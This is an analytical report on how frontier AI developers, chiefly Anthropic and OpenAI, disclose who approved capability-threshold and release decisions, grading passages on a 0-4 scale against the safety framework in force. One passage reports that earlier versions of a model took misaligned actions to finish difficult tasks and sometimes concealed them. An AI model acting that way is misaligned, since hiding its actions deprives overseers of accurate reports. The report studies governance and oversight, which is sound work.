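# Who signed off? Statements of decision authority in frontier AI system cards

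## What a sign-off statement is and how to grade one

Frontier AI developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Since 2023 a number of them have published safety frameworks, which are their own policies on severe risks, chiefly help with chemical or biological weapons, large cyberattacks, and the loss of human control over AI systems. Each framework sets out which dangers the company will test for, how capable a model must become before it needs stronger safeguards, what those safeguards are, and who decides. Anthropic issued the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023, and OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, counted twelve companies with a published framework.

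Frameworks rely on capability thresholds. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), a capability threshold is a level of ability, fixed in advance, at which a model poses meaningfully more risk under its existing safeguards and so needs stronger ones. One threshold is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. If a model reaches it, Anthropic must meet a higher standard of protection, called ASL-3, against misuse of the model and theft of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

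A system card, which some developers call a model card, is the document a developer publishes with a model to report its testing, safeguards and conclusions about risk. It describes one model at one point in time, whereas a framework makes commitments about every model the company will build. Stelling and colleagues scored only frameworks, roughly because a practice described in one card may never be repeated. Samadi (2026), in *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, argues that cards, once minor supplements to technical papers, are now part of how a developer answers publicly for a model.

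A sign-off statement is any passage in a developer's public documentation that identifies who made, approved or reviewed a threshold or release decision. The system card is the natural place for one, though developers also put them in blog posts and separate risk reports.

### Why look for a named decision-maker

Outsiders have little information for judging whether a company followed its framework. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes an information gap between the people who carry out a framework and nearly everyone else, including the company's own senior managers, directors and many employees. *A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation* (Samadi) lists what a public reader may be unable to inspect: the underlying evaluations, the deliberations of an internal advisory group, details the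 company withholds for security, and the exact standard used to judge a safeguard adequate. Some of that secrecy is legitimate, because the details could help people misuse the model.

A company can usually disclose who approved a release with little risk to security. Outsiders can then compare that with what the company's framework promised, because whether the chief executive approved a release, for example, has a definite answer. They can't check most of a framework this way. Stelling and colleagues rated twelve companies on how well they define the risk they are willing to accept, and all scored below 25%, often because their thresholds use words like "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them measurably.

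Frameworks also tend to be firmer on this point. Ten of the twelve scored 50% or more for setting out how the company makes go or no-go decisions, and six of those scored 75%. This was the strongest element in the decision-making part of the assessment. According to the same study, however, it is often unclear who has the final say or a veto over significant steps such as pausing development. So an outsider will sometimes find a name in the card but nothing definite in the framework to check it against.

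### Three decisions

A sentence such as "we judged the model safe to release" can cover three separate judgements. The first is the threshold determination, on whether the model has reached a capability threshold. The second is whether the safeguards are good enough for a model of that ability. The third is the release decision, on whether to deploy the model, hold it back, or deploy it under conditions, for instance to a small group of customers.

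The frameworks separate decisions about capability, safeguards and deployment. Anthropic's 2025 policy has a section on each, with deployment following from the first two. METR (2025), a non-profit AI safety organisation, uses the same order in a sample framework, where the developer compares risk results with tiers, weighs the mitigations against the measured risk, and only then decides whether to proceed. At OpenAI, staff write one report on whether a model has crossed a threshold and another on the safeguards, and *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) bases the deployment recommendation on both.

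The separation matters because a developer can get one of the three right and another wrong, and because different people may be responsible for each. The timing also differs. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a model at the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before deployment, while a model at the "Critical" level also needs them during development. A Critical determination is therefore due well before anyone decides on a release, and may first appear somewhere other than a system card. OpenAI announced its first Critical determination, about the cybersecurity abilities of its model Astra, in a separate post, *Path to Astra*, on 1 September 2026.

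A threshold determination can also be a statement of uncertainty. Anthropic's 2025 policy required the company to show that a model was far enough below a threshold, or else to act as though the model had crossed it. Under that rule, "We could not rule it out" is a determination, with the same consequences for safeguards as a finding that the model crossed the threshold.

### Four roles

People can have four roles in any of these decisions. Some study the evidence and recommend what to do. Some decide. Some oversee the deciders and may have the power to reverse them. Others are only informed once the decision is final. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group recommends, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees. Under Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the chief executive and a designated officer decide on the company's periodic risk report, then inform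 the board and an outside trust.

A title often doesn't show what role a person or body has in the decision. At Naver, a South Korean internet company, the board or its risk management committee makes the final decision, whereas OpenAI's directors have an oversight role. The "Frontier AI Governance Board" at G42, an Emirati AI company, is a committee of company officers, including the general counsel and the head of technology risk, and is separate from the board of directors. Stelling and colleagues could not tell from Anthropic's 2025 policy whether its responsible officer should be counted among those who decide or those who advise and challenge.

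The verb in a sign-off statement also needs careful reading. "The board reviewed the release" could mean that directors approved it, that they had the power to stop it and chose not to, or that they only read a memo about it afterward. A reader can rarely tell which without checking the developer's safety framework.

### A scale from 0 to 4

The scale below measures how much a reader learns about who decided. It is this report's own, and no developer or regulator has endorsed it. All the example sentences are invented.

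| Grade | What the documentation contains | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A conclusion, with no decision-maker and no process | "The model remains below the biology threshold." |
| 1 | "We determined" or the like, with no body named | "We determined that the model remains below the biology threshold." |
| 2 | A general description of a body or a process | "Our safety committee examines test results before each major release." |
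| 3 | A claim that a named body acted on this model | "The safety committee examined this model's test results and the chief executive approved its release." |
| 4 | The same, with a date, the evidence considered, and any conditions or dissent | "On 4 March the chief executive approved release without web access, after reading the committee's report of 27 February, from which one member dissented." |

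The difference between 0 and 1 is small. A company that writes "we" commits itself to having made a judgement, but it may have thousands of employees, and the reader cannot tell which of them made it. The difference between 2 and 3 matters most, and it can be as slight as a change of tense. A company that writes "examined this model's results" instead of "examines" is claiming that a specific event happened, rather than describing a habit.

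OpenAI's *Path to Astra* states, "We now believe Astra meets the Critical cybersecurity capability threshold". The rest of the sentence ties the threshold to the Preparedness Framework but doesn't identify who applied it, so the sentence alone earns grade 1. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a general post from November 2026 on how the company handles risk at each stage, earns grade 2. It names two bodies that receive its determinations, the advisory group and the board committee. However, the passage describes general practice and states that determinations "may be reviewed", so a reader can't be sure that the review happens every time.

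Each of the three decisions gets its own grade, based on the most informative passage about it, so a card can earn 3 for its threshold determination and 0 for its release decision. A title such as "the chief executive" counts as a name. "Following the process in our framework, we determined" earns 2 because it refers to a process but not to a body. For grade 4, a company that had no dissent or conditions to report should say so, because otherwise readers can't tell whether there were none or the writers left them out.

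Graders will still disagree about borderline statements. Stelling and colleagues graded frameworks on a finer scale, with seven steps from 0% to 100%, and had two researchers check the scores that two others had assigned. They still conceded that the line between "partially" and "moderately" addressed is not always sharp. To address this, they published the quotation and the reasoning behind each of their 780 scores. Anyone grading sign-off statements should likewise publish their reasoning and print the passage next to the grade.

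### Does it fit the framework in force that day?

The grade doesn't measure whether the right people decided. That is judged separately, by whether the statement matches, contradicts or leaves open what the framework in force at the time required. Suppose the framework has a safety committee advise and the chief executive decide. "The chief executive approved the release on the committee's advice" matches it. "The head of product approved the release" contradicts it, no matter how many dates and documents the company adds, so a very detailed statement can be the best evidence of a breach. "We approved the release" leaves the matter open, as nearly every grade 1 statement will.

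The date matters because frameworks change quickly. Anthropic (2026) publicly lists its policy's versions, four of which took effect between 24 February and 26 May 2026. Version 3.2, in force from 29 April, gave the company's outside trust the power to approve Anthropic's choice of external reviewers for its risk reports. A statement that management alone had picked a reviewer would therefore have described a breach on 30 April but not on 28 April.

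Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported on 18 August that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. Two weeks later, OpenAI designated Astra as Critical and linked the threshold to its framework announcement of April 2025. Someone who checks that designation a year later against the framework then on the website will probably be using the wrong text. If a statement has no date, the card's publication date is the best available substitute, though the decision may be older than the card and may fall under an earlier version of the framework.

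### Stating a process and following it

Even a grade 4 statement that fully matches the framework is the company's own account of its conduct. Samadi writes of published decision procedures generally that "a route is not the same as a completed public proof." Homewood and colleagues sort the evidence a reviewer could use into four kinds: structural information on how an organisation intends to govern itself, such as public documents and organisation charts; procedural information, such as internal reports; operational information, such as staff interviews; and technical information, such as monitoring systems and code. A reader with only a system card has a public document and no internal reports, interviews or systems to check it against.

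Statements with higher grades make claims that can turn out to be false. If a company writes that its chief executive approved a release on 4 March after reading a particular report, an employee, a director or a later investigator can look for the report. If the company writes only "we determined", they have nothing to look for. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026), which discusses automated decisions in fields such as fraud detection, separates evidence that someone followed a process from evidence that lets others reconstruct whether the process was adequate to the risk. A grade 4 statement is neither kind of evidence, but an investigator with access can use it to find both.

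Companies do not always follow their written processes. In October 2024, a year into its policy, Anthropic reviewed its compliance and publicly reported four shortfalls, all of which it judged to pose minimal risk. One round of evaluations finished three days late. Some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Leaving these out can make a model look weaker than it is. An outsider could not have found the shortfalls by reading the policy. A sign-off statement would not necessarily have revealed them either, because an officer can truthfully approve a model based on tests that fell short.

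A company can also follow its process and still reach the wrong decision. Homewood and colleagues distinguish a compliance review, which checks whether a company kept to its framework, from an adequacy review, which checks whether the framework and the way the company applies it are good enough. Anthropic commits to an outside review about once a year and limits it to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes".

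Low grades need equal caution. Stelling and colleagues note that cards vary in depth even between models from the same company, and that a company may manage risk better than it discloses. Detailed commitments can create legal exposure, which gives lawyers a reason to cut a sentence about who approved what. The final approval may also come after the card is written. A reader who sees only "We determined" can't tell whether a committee debated the model at length or never met. Stelling and colleagues do criticize companies for low framework scores, because they think companies should publish the practices they look for. The same criticism is fair for a card that identifies no decision-maker, but it is a criticism of disclosure and far from evidence that anyone skipped a step.

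## Anthropic: the Responsible Scaling Officer, the CEO and the board

Until 24 February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), the staff member in charge of carrying out its Responsible Scaling Policy, decided whether each model that went through full testing was safe enough. Since then, they have instead approved a periodic Risk Report that covers many models at once.

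GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the RSO role dates from the first policy, in 2023. Much of the rest has changed. The table follows the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) and lists only the changes that affect who decides, who advises and who is informed.

| Version | In force from | Change to the roles |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Introduced Capability Reports and Safeguards Reports, gave the RSO more duties, added internal critique and outside expert input |
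| 2.1 and 2.2 | 31 March and 14 May 2025 | None listed |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Rewrote the policy around Risk Reports |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clarified how the company uses staff feedback on Risk Reports |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Gave the outside trust regular briefings and a say over external review |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Refined when a single model needs its own published analysis |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Let a Risk Report stop at a date up to 30 days before publication; narrowed the staff who must see the unredacted text from everyone with regular clearance to at least 200 people |

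In version 2.0, Anthropic also dropped the idea of having the board approve evaluations in advance, because its most accurate tests were changing too often for that to be practical.

### Version 2.2: a decision on each model

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), staff first checked whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to go through full testing. A model qualified if it showed at least a fourfold rise in effective compute on tests in the risky areas, or if six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. Effective compute combines the computing power used in training with improvements in algorithms. The Responsible Scaling Officer could also order full testing in other cases. A model that met none of these conditions needed no further testing, so the card for a minor release might have had no new determination to report.

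Full testing had four parts. Staff had to map the ways an attacker could use the model, run tests, show that people with realistic resources could not draw the dangerous ability out of it, and forecast informally how the results might change before the next round. The decision then went as follows:

1. Staff compiled a Capability Report with the findings, an argument that the model was far enough below the threshold, and recommendations on deployment.
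2. The CEO and the RSO read it, made "the ultimate determination" on the threshold and decided any deployment questions.
3. Colleagues and outside experts commented on the report and on the two officers' conclusions.
4. If the CEO and RSO chose to deploy, they shared their decision, the report and the feedback with the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a body outside the company, "before moving forward".

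Anthropic's commitment to internal critique was limited. Comments normally served to improve the company's methods for next time. The CEO and RSO would "likely" ask for feedback before deciding, but only on "high-stakes issues". If a card from this period describes an internal team criticizing the draft before the determination, Anthropic did more than its policy strictly required.

Under version 2.2, the board and the trust received papers before the company went ahead with a model, which left time for someone to object. The process did not include a vote by directors or trustees.

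When Anthropic had to treat a model as past the threshold, a second document, the Safeguards Report, went to the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) by the same route. They had to re-approve the safeguards at least once a year. They could also approve interim measures that gave the same assurance but were faster to put in place. The RSO alone could limit further training of a model that was just below the threshold.

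For any release between May 2025 and February 2026, a statement that matches the framework would credit the determination to the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer together. Anthropic had promised to publish summaries of both kinds of report when it deployed a model, but not to say who had signed the reports.

### Version 3.4: a decision on each Risk Report

Anthropic said it made the February 2026 rewrite partly because the old question had become hard to answer. Some models had clearly approached a threshold, but the company was quite unsure whether they had passed it. In biology, for example, the models passed most of the quick tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were too weak to show that it was high. The company supported a large laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous, and such studies take so long that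 stronger models are available before they finish.

A Risk Report describes the dangers, the models' abilities and the protections in place, and reaches an overall judgement. Under version 3.4, the company's experts assess the risks and write a draft. Other staff then look for weak methods and missing evidence, and Anthropic usually also asks outsiders it trusts for comments. The CEO and the RSO receive the draft and the feedback, approve the report, and make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate and on "any downstream deployment or development plans". They then promptly share their decisions, the report and the internal feedback with the board and the LTBT.

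Unlike in version 2.2, staff criticism now routinely comes before the decision. The board and the trust now receive notice after the approval, whereas they previously received it between the decision and the launch. I'd call the first change a clear improvement on paper and the second a loss, since a director who learns of a decision afterward has less chance to stop it.

The CEO and Responsible Scaling Officer can approve a report on their own, with one exception. Anthropic may argue that its models add little risk because other companies' models already pose the same risk, which the policy calls a marginal risk analysis. If that argument "plays a major role" in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both explicitly approve the report.

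Anthropic must publish a comparison with its competitors if it judges the industry-wide risk to be high and rests its case even partly on marginal risk. It needs the board's approval only if marginal risk plays a major role. If marginal risk plays a smaller role, Anthropic must still publish the comparison, but only the RSO and the CEO have to sign off. The policy does not specify who decides whether the role is major, although the RSO is generally responsible for judgement calls on interpretation.

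The RSO also kept a duty that concerns individual models, which version 3.4 describes as "approving relevant model development or deployment decisions based on our risk assessments". The wording is nearly the same as in version 2.2, which had "capability and safeguard" instead of "risk". Version 3.4 doesn't define "relevant", but it would be odd if the term excluded the release of a new flagship model.

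All of this concerns Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). The company handles its legal duties, such as those under California's SB 53, in separate documents, chiefly its Frontier Compliance Framework. Its Transparency Hub, the web page where it reports on its commitments, covers both frameworks under one heading, but that doesn't make them one procedure. The CEO and Responsible Scaling Officer named under the RSP are not necessarily the people who answer for the company under the Frontier Compliance Framework.

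### What Anthropic has written about its decisions

The clearest statement comes from the older period, in the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. Its section "Release decision process" states that the RSO and the CEO made the determination. This statement gets grade 3 on the scale from 0 to 4 for the threshold determination, and it matches version 2.2. A reader can infer that the same two people decided on the release itself, because version 2.2 also assigned them the deployment questions, but an inference from the framework doesn't raise the statement's grade.

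Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026. On 10 February, Anthropic posted an update about the threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. "Our determination is that Claude Opus 4.6 does not cross this threshold," it wrote, which is a grade 1 statement. In the same post, the company conceded that ruling the threshold out was becoming increasingly difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Because the determination depended on people's judgement, the missing names matter more than they would if it had followed from a test score.

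Anthropic didn't rely on that judgement alone. When it launched Opus 4.5, it had promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. Sabotage here means a model using its access inside an organisation to tamper with systems or decisions. Anthropic published the report on Opus 4.6 with the February post, even though its determination meant the policy didn't require one.

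Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the first under version 3, came out later that month. Its executive summary reads, "We currently believe that risks are low for each of our priority threat models", and adds that the company believes its work to date passes a cost-benefit test for society. The summary mentions no officer, so this is also grade 1. The overall risk-benefit determination, which the CEO and RSO had to approve, has its own section. According to the table of contents, that section, the review of past decisions and the start of the appendices are all on page 91 of about 100, so the determination takes up at most a page.

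In April, Anthropic published a risk update, apparently on Mythos Preview, a model stronger than Opus 4.6. The company rated the risk as very low but higher than before. It reported that earlier versions of the model had been willing to take misaligned actions to finish difficult tasks and, in rare cases, had actively concealed what they did. It then wrote "we do not believe" that this significantly raised the risk of serious harm. This is another grade 1 statement of a judgement that reasonable colleagues could have disputed.

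Opus 5 came out in July, after version 3.4 had taken effect. Its card's table of contents lists no "Release decision process" section. Anthropic explains its process for assessing risk in section 2.1.2 without naming an officer, so that section gets grade 2. The card as a whole would get a higher grade if an officer were named elsewhere in it.

The second Risk Report, of August 2026, raised a new question about sign-off. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company had raised its estimate of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. According to *Anthropic Risk Report*, a long review by the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz, Anthropic's argument led to a rating of "very low", but the company chose "low" out of caution because its uncertainty had grown. Someone therefore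 set a higher rating than the one the formal argument led to. It could have been the drafters, their internal critics, or the CEO and RSO at the approval stage. If it was the CEO and RSO, the approval step changed the rating, and that would be worth telling the public.

### Did the names move to the Risk Reports?

The Opus 4.5 card has a "Release decision process" section, and the Opus 5 card does not. The innocent explanation is that the policy changed. Version 2.2 of the Responsible Scaling Policy called for a determination on each model, which the card could report. Version 3 has no such step, so the card has no determination to report. The CEO and RSO now approve a report on all the models together.

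The rewrite of 24 February 2026 falls between the two cards, and its rule changes explain why a section on one model's determination would be dropped.

Version 3 explains less of this anonymous wording than it seems to. The RSO still approves relevant deployment decisions under version 3.4, so there should still be an officer to name in a card like the one for Opus 5. Anthropic also wrote "our determination" about Opus 4.6, without naming anyone, two weeks before the new rules took effect, when the old ones still required the CEO and RSO to decide. That was in a post, and posts are often worded more loosely than cards, but version 3 can't explain its wording.

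The stronger test is whether Risk Reports name the approvers. If approval moved from cards to Risk Reports and Anthropic stayed as open about it, the first Risk Report should have told readers early on that the CEO and RSO approved it. Anthropic instead writes "we believe" throughout the executive summary. Version 3.4 of the policy has a long list of what a Risk Report must contain, including threat models, evidence, protections and the reasons the benefits justify the risks, but the list doesn't include the approvers' names or the date of approval.

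The closest item on the list applies when Anthropic starts using a powerful model internally between two reports. The next report must then discuss how the company made that decision and whether it still looks reasonable. The company has no similar duty for public releases, and adding one would restore much of what the Opus 4.5 card offered.

Anthropic could answer that its public policy already identifies the approvers. Since a Risk Report needs their approval, anyone reading a published report can conclude that both officers approved it. The policy does show who is responsible, but this conclusion holds only if Anthropic followed its procedure, and the reason for wanting a statement is to check whether it did.

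### How long a new model can wait for a report

A Risk Report covers models up to a coverage date, which may be up to 30 days before publication. The next report must follow within six months of publication. A model that Anthropic releases the day after a coverage date could therefore be on sale for about seven months before any Risk Report covers it.

Anthropic published its second report on 14 August 2026, covering the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The gap between those dates is the full 30 days allowed, and Opus 5 came out during it. The next report is due within six months, by 14 February 2027, so Opus 5 may wait six to seven months for a report that covers it.

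Version 3.4 introduced the 30-day allowance on 8 July, only a week before the coverage date. Anthropic explained that it holds Risk Reports to a higher standard of thoroughness than system cards and didn't want to squeeze in last-minute changes. That seems reasonable for a 186-page document, but the allowance also means that a report may leave out the most recent model, which people are most likely to ask about.

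Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it publicly deploys a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. For a model used only inside the company, the equivalent analysis is due within 30 days of the company determining that the model's risks significantly exceed those of earlier models. That determination may come some time after staff begin using the model.

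The requirement for a new analysis is narrower than it first appears. It depends only on capability, and the comparison is with the most capable model analysed so far, even if few outsiders can use that model. Once Anthropic has published an analysis of a very strong model with restricted access, it can release a somewhat weaker one to the general public without a new analysis. The weaker model can pose a greater risk of misuse because far more people will have access to it.

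The approval procedure in version 3.4 applies to "the Risk Report". Anthropic describes the single-model analyses as separate from Risk Reports and gives no approval step for them. Anthropic publishes these analyses between reports, usually about its newest and strongest model, where a reader would most want to see the CEO's sign-off. The only approval requirement in the written policy that covers them is the RSO's general duty to approve deployment decisions.

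Under version 2.2 the determination came before the release, although testing and the decision on it were only "ideally" finished within about a month. Under version 3 a model can be on sale for months before the two officers approve any report that covers it.

### Models Anthropic kept back

Anthropic made two prominent decisions to hold a model back in 2026, and the policy's approval rules have surprisingly little to do with either.

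Anthropic did not put Mythos Preview on general sale. Its website lists the model under Project Glasswing, an access programme that the company was extending to about 150 more organisations. Version 2.2 of the RSP committed Anthropic to consider similar limits, such as tiered access or phased release, for models with strong hacking abilities, and to keep studying the danger, but it set no cyber threshold. Version 3.4 has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and for automated research, but still none for cyberattacks. So if Anthropic held a model back because of its hacking ability, the CEO and RSO had no RSP threshold to apply.

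Version 3.1, in force from 2 April, also clarified that Anthropic remains free to take measures such as pausing development even where the policy doesn't require them. This is sensible, but the RSP doesn't require a Capability Report for a voluntary restriction, or documented approval unless the restriction is part of the plans approved with a Risk Report, so readers depend on what the company chooses to explain.

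The August Risk Report disclosed the other case, an internal system that Anthropic calls "Model 2". Axios reported that Anthropic had no plan to release it, although it appears more powerful than Mythos, and that the company was not slowing its development generally. Mowshowitz describes Model 2 as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, the later model in that line. On a test of how far a model can substitute for Anthropic's own researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. He speculated that Anthropic might be holding Model 2 back because it is specialised for internal work, because it is too dangerous to release, or because the company worries about speeding up its competitors.

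The disclosure is a point in favour of Risk Reports, because an unreleased model has no system card and the public might never have heard of Model 2 under the old arrangement. The same score bears on Anthropic's automated research threshold, which is reached if its models could fully replace its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. When a model is well short of that but moving toward it, it would help to know who looked at the score and what they concluded.

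### Can two insiders judge?

Neither the CEO nor the RSO is independent of the company whose models they approve. The CEO has to raise money, keep customers and stay ahead of rivals, and the RSO is an employee. Neither would qualify as a reviewer under Anthropic's own rules for outside review of its Risk Reports, which bar reviewing organisations from having a financial interest in Anthropic and individual reviewers from having close personal relationships with anyone there.

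In version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic writes that the best way to implement its recommendations for the industry is probably for third parties to determine which developers' safety arguments are adequate. For the most dangerous level of capability, it also recommends controls on insiders, including the CEO. These recommendations are for the future, and for now someone inside the company has to be able to stop a launch, which an officer without authority over the business couldn't do.

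Anthropic's more practical reply is that other people oversee the process. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) receive the internal criticism along with the report, so they can see whether staff objected. At least 200 employees read the full text. Staff can report suspected breaches anonymously and to someone other than the RSO, including a director if the complaint is about the RSO. The board gets quarterly updates on these complaints. The LTBT can ask for an outside review of a Risk Report, but by Mowshowitz's account it had not done so in August, and he thought it should at least do so next time.

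These arrangements make it harder for the two officers to hide a bad decision, but they don't give anyone else a vote on an ordinary one. Directors and trustees must approve a Risk Report only when it relies heavily on the argument from marginal risk, which applies when the company has found the industry-wide risk to be high. As long as the CEO and RSO conclude that risks are low, their two signatures are enough. The conclusion that suits the business therefore needs the fewest people to agree. I don't think this shows bad faith, but a rule requiring board approval whenever a risk rating went up would have sent the August report to the directors.

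The two officers also propose changes to the policy, including its thresholds, and the board approves them after consulting the LTBT. Anthropic revised its automated-research threshold in April and July 2026, and its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons in May. It described the April change as mostly a clarification and admitted in July that the automated-research threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize". Mowshowitz finds the new research wording acceptable but worries that the new weapons threshold is based only on whether AI can replace scarce human experts, which leaves out other routes. He also complains more generally that companies tend to adjust a threshold when a model technically crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and that people rushing to release a model will find reasons to do so.

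He concedes that if rules could never be relaxed, nobody would make them strict in the first place. He also thinks that Anthropic and OpenAI have so far made what seem like good decisions about what to release. But he wants a much higher standard for changing the rules, especially when a particular model is awaiting release. The board's approval is a real formal safeguard, but outsiders can't tell whether it was careful or routine without a published account of what the directors asked or changed.

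Under version 3, the CEO and RSO had to judge Anthropic's February assessment of the risk from automated R&D adequate before the company could publish it. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its finding that this risk was very low, which is some evidence that an outsider can reach a different view from the two officers.

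Neither version has a rule for disagreements between the CEO and the RSO. Both refer to a joint determination, and perhaps in practice the CEO's view prevails, or the RSO can block a decision by withholding approval. A sign-off statement with a line on dissent would answer this question for a particular model, but none of the passages graded here has one.

### The tally

The grades below apply to individual passages in two system cards and three other publications, and not to every card Anthropic has published.

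| Document | Date | Version in force | Who decided, in Anthropic's words | Grade | Fit with the framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 system card | November 2025 | 2.2 | The RSO and the CEO | 3 | Matches |
| Update on Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 2.2 | "Our determination" | 1 | Leaves open |
| First Risk Report, executive summary | February 2026 | 3.0 | "We currently believe" | 1 | Leaves open |
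| Risk update, apparently on Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 3.1 or 3.2 | "We do not believe" | 1 | Leaves open |
| Opus 5 system card, section 2.1.2 | July 2026 | 3.4 | A process, with no officer | 2 | Leaves open |

One passage scores 3, one scores 2 and three score 1. None scores 4, and none contradicts the framework. The two system cards score higher than the three other documents, which counts somewhat against the idea that Risk Reports have replaced system cards as the place where the public learns who decided.

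## OpenAI: the Safety Advisory Group, the CEO and the board committee

At OpenAI, the chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, has the final say on a release. An internal Safety Advisory Group (SAG) weighs the evidence and makes recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) oversees the decisions. These rules come from version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025. In writing about its two main releases of summer 2026, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI mostly attributed its decisions to "we".

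### From test results to a release

The framework tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (speeding up AI research). Each has a High threshold, where a model significantly worsens existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical threshold, where it could create an unprecedented one. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

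The process applies to any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a threshold, unless an existing report on safeguards already deals with the risk. That takes in every frontier model OpenAI plans to release, and also agents that only its own staff will use, if they substantially advance the state of the art. A change in how people can use an old model, such as publishing its weights, can start the process again. If it is unclear whether a model is covered, the SAG decides. The steps are:

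1. Staff run automated tests. Each has an "indicative threshold", a score fixed in advance that suggests the model may have reached the real capability threshold.
2. The results go to the SAG in a Capabilities Report.
3. The SAG finds that the model has crossed the threshold, finds that it has not, or asks for a "deep dive", which means slower and costlier evidence such as laboratory studies or outside testing.
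4. For a model over a threshold, staff compile a Safeguards Report. It lists the ways severe harm could come about in this deployment, how well the safeguards work against each, and how much risk remains.
5. The SAG recommends deployment, asks for more evidence on the safeguards, or finds them insufficient and proposes stronger ones or a more limited release.
6. The CEO or the CEO's designate makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk.
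7. The SSC can review the decision, and the board can reverse it or order a different course.

Step 3 depends on more than test scores. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. The SAG is supposed to weigh all the evidence, including how sound the tests were, so two careful groups could reach different conclusions from the same Capabilities Report.

The framework is slightly unclear about who decides whether a model has crossed a threshold. In the main text, the SAG's role is to "determine" this, but an appendix on decision-making gives OpenAI Leadership "all final decisions". The natural reading is that the SAG makes the finding and the CEO can overrule it. A statement that matches version 2 would therefore credit the threshold finding to the SAG and the release to the CEO or a designate. "The SAG approved the release" would not match, because the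 group only recommends. It does approve the threat models, which describe how a model could lead to severe harm and from which OpenAI derives its thresholds.

### What the SAG cannot do

The same appendix limits the SAG's independence. OpenAI Leadership, which the framework defines as the CEO or a person the CEO designates, appoints the members and the chair. Members serve for one year, and Leadership can reappoint them. The chair makes any final decision the group needs, so the SAG can reach a decision even when its members disagree.

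Leadership can also decide without the SAG taking part. OpenAI states this "for the avoidance of doubt" and adds that the SAG cannot "filibuster". This is in some tension with the later statement that final decisions are "informed by SAG's recommendations". Presumably the CEO will normally wait for a recommendation but needn't do so if the group stalls.

There is a decent case for this arrangement, because having one decision-maker makes responsibility clear. If the advisory group could block a launch by failing to finish its review, it would hold a veto that nobody had openly given it, and outsiders would struggle to tell who was responsible for the delay. The weakness is that the CEO appoints the people who are supposed to tell the CEO that a launch is unsafe, and their seats come up for renewal every year. The framework also asks the SAG to keep any further measures it recommends as "targeted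 and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk.

Version 2 doesn't give the Safety Advisory Group's size, name its members or reserve seats for any department. It describes the group as cross-functional and made up of OpenAI leaders. When OpenAI announced version 2, it called the members "internal safety leaders", which would be a narrower group. An outsider can't tell how many of them work on products.

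If OpenAI wrote that its chief executive had approved a release, readers still wouldn't know whether the SAG had advised it, opposed it or not taken part, since the framework permits all three. At Anthropic, under the rules that applied until February 2026, the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer had to decide together, so naming both was enough to show that the required people had acted. An OpenAI statement would need to include the SAG's recommendation and the name of the person who decided to be as informative. Mentioning only "leadership" would be even less informative than naming the CEO, because the designate could be anyone.

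OpenAI may also lower its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. It must rigorously confirm the facts, judge that overall risk won't meaningfully rise, acknowledge the change publicly and stay more protective than the competitor. OpenAI doesn't require extra approval for this, but Anthropic requires its board and its outside trust to approve a Risk Report that relies heavily on a similar argument.

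### What the board committee does

The SSC will have "visibility into processes", can review decisions, and can demand reports from Leadership. Version 2 doesn't require the SSC's consent for any launch or set a deadline for telling the committee about one. The full board holds the power to reverse a decision "where necessary".

Reversing a decision after launch can be much less effective than reversing it before. OpenAI can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. Under Anthropic's old policy, directors received the documents before the company went ahead. OpenAI's directors may well receive them beforehand too, but its framework doesn't require this.

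The framework allows a review by the SSC but doesn't require one, so an OpenAI card that reported such a review would give outsiders new information.

### Which text is in force

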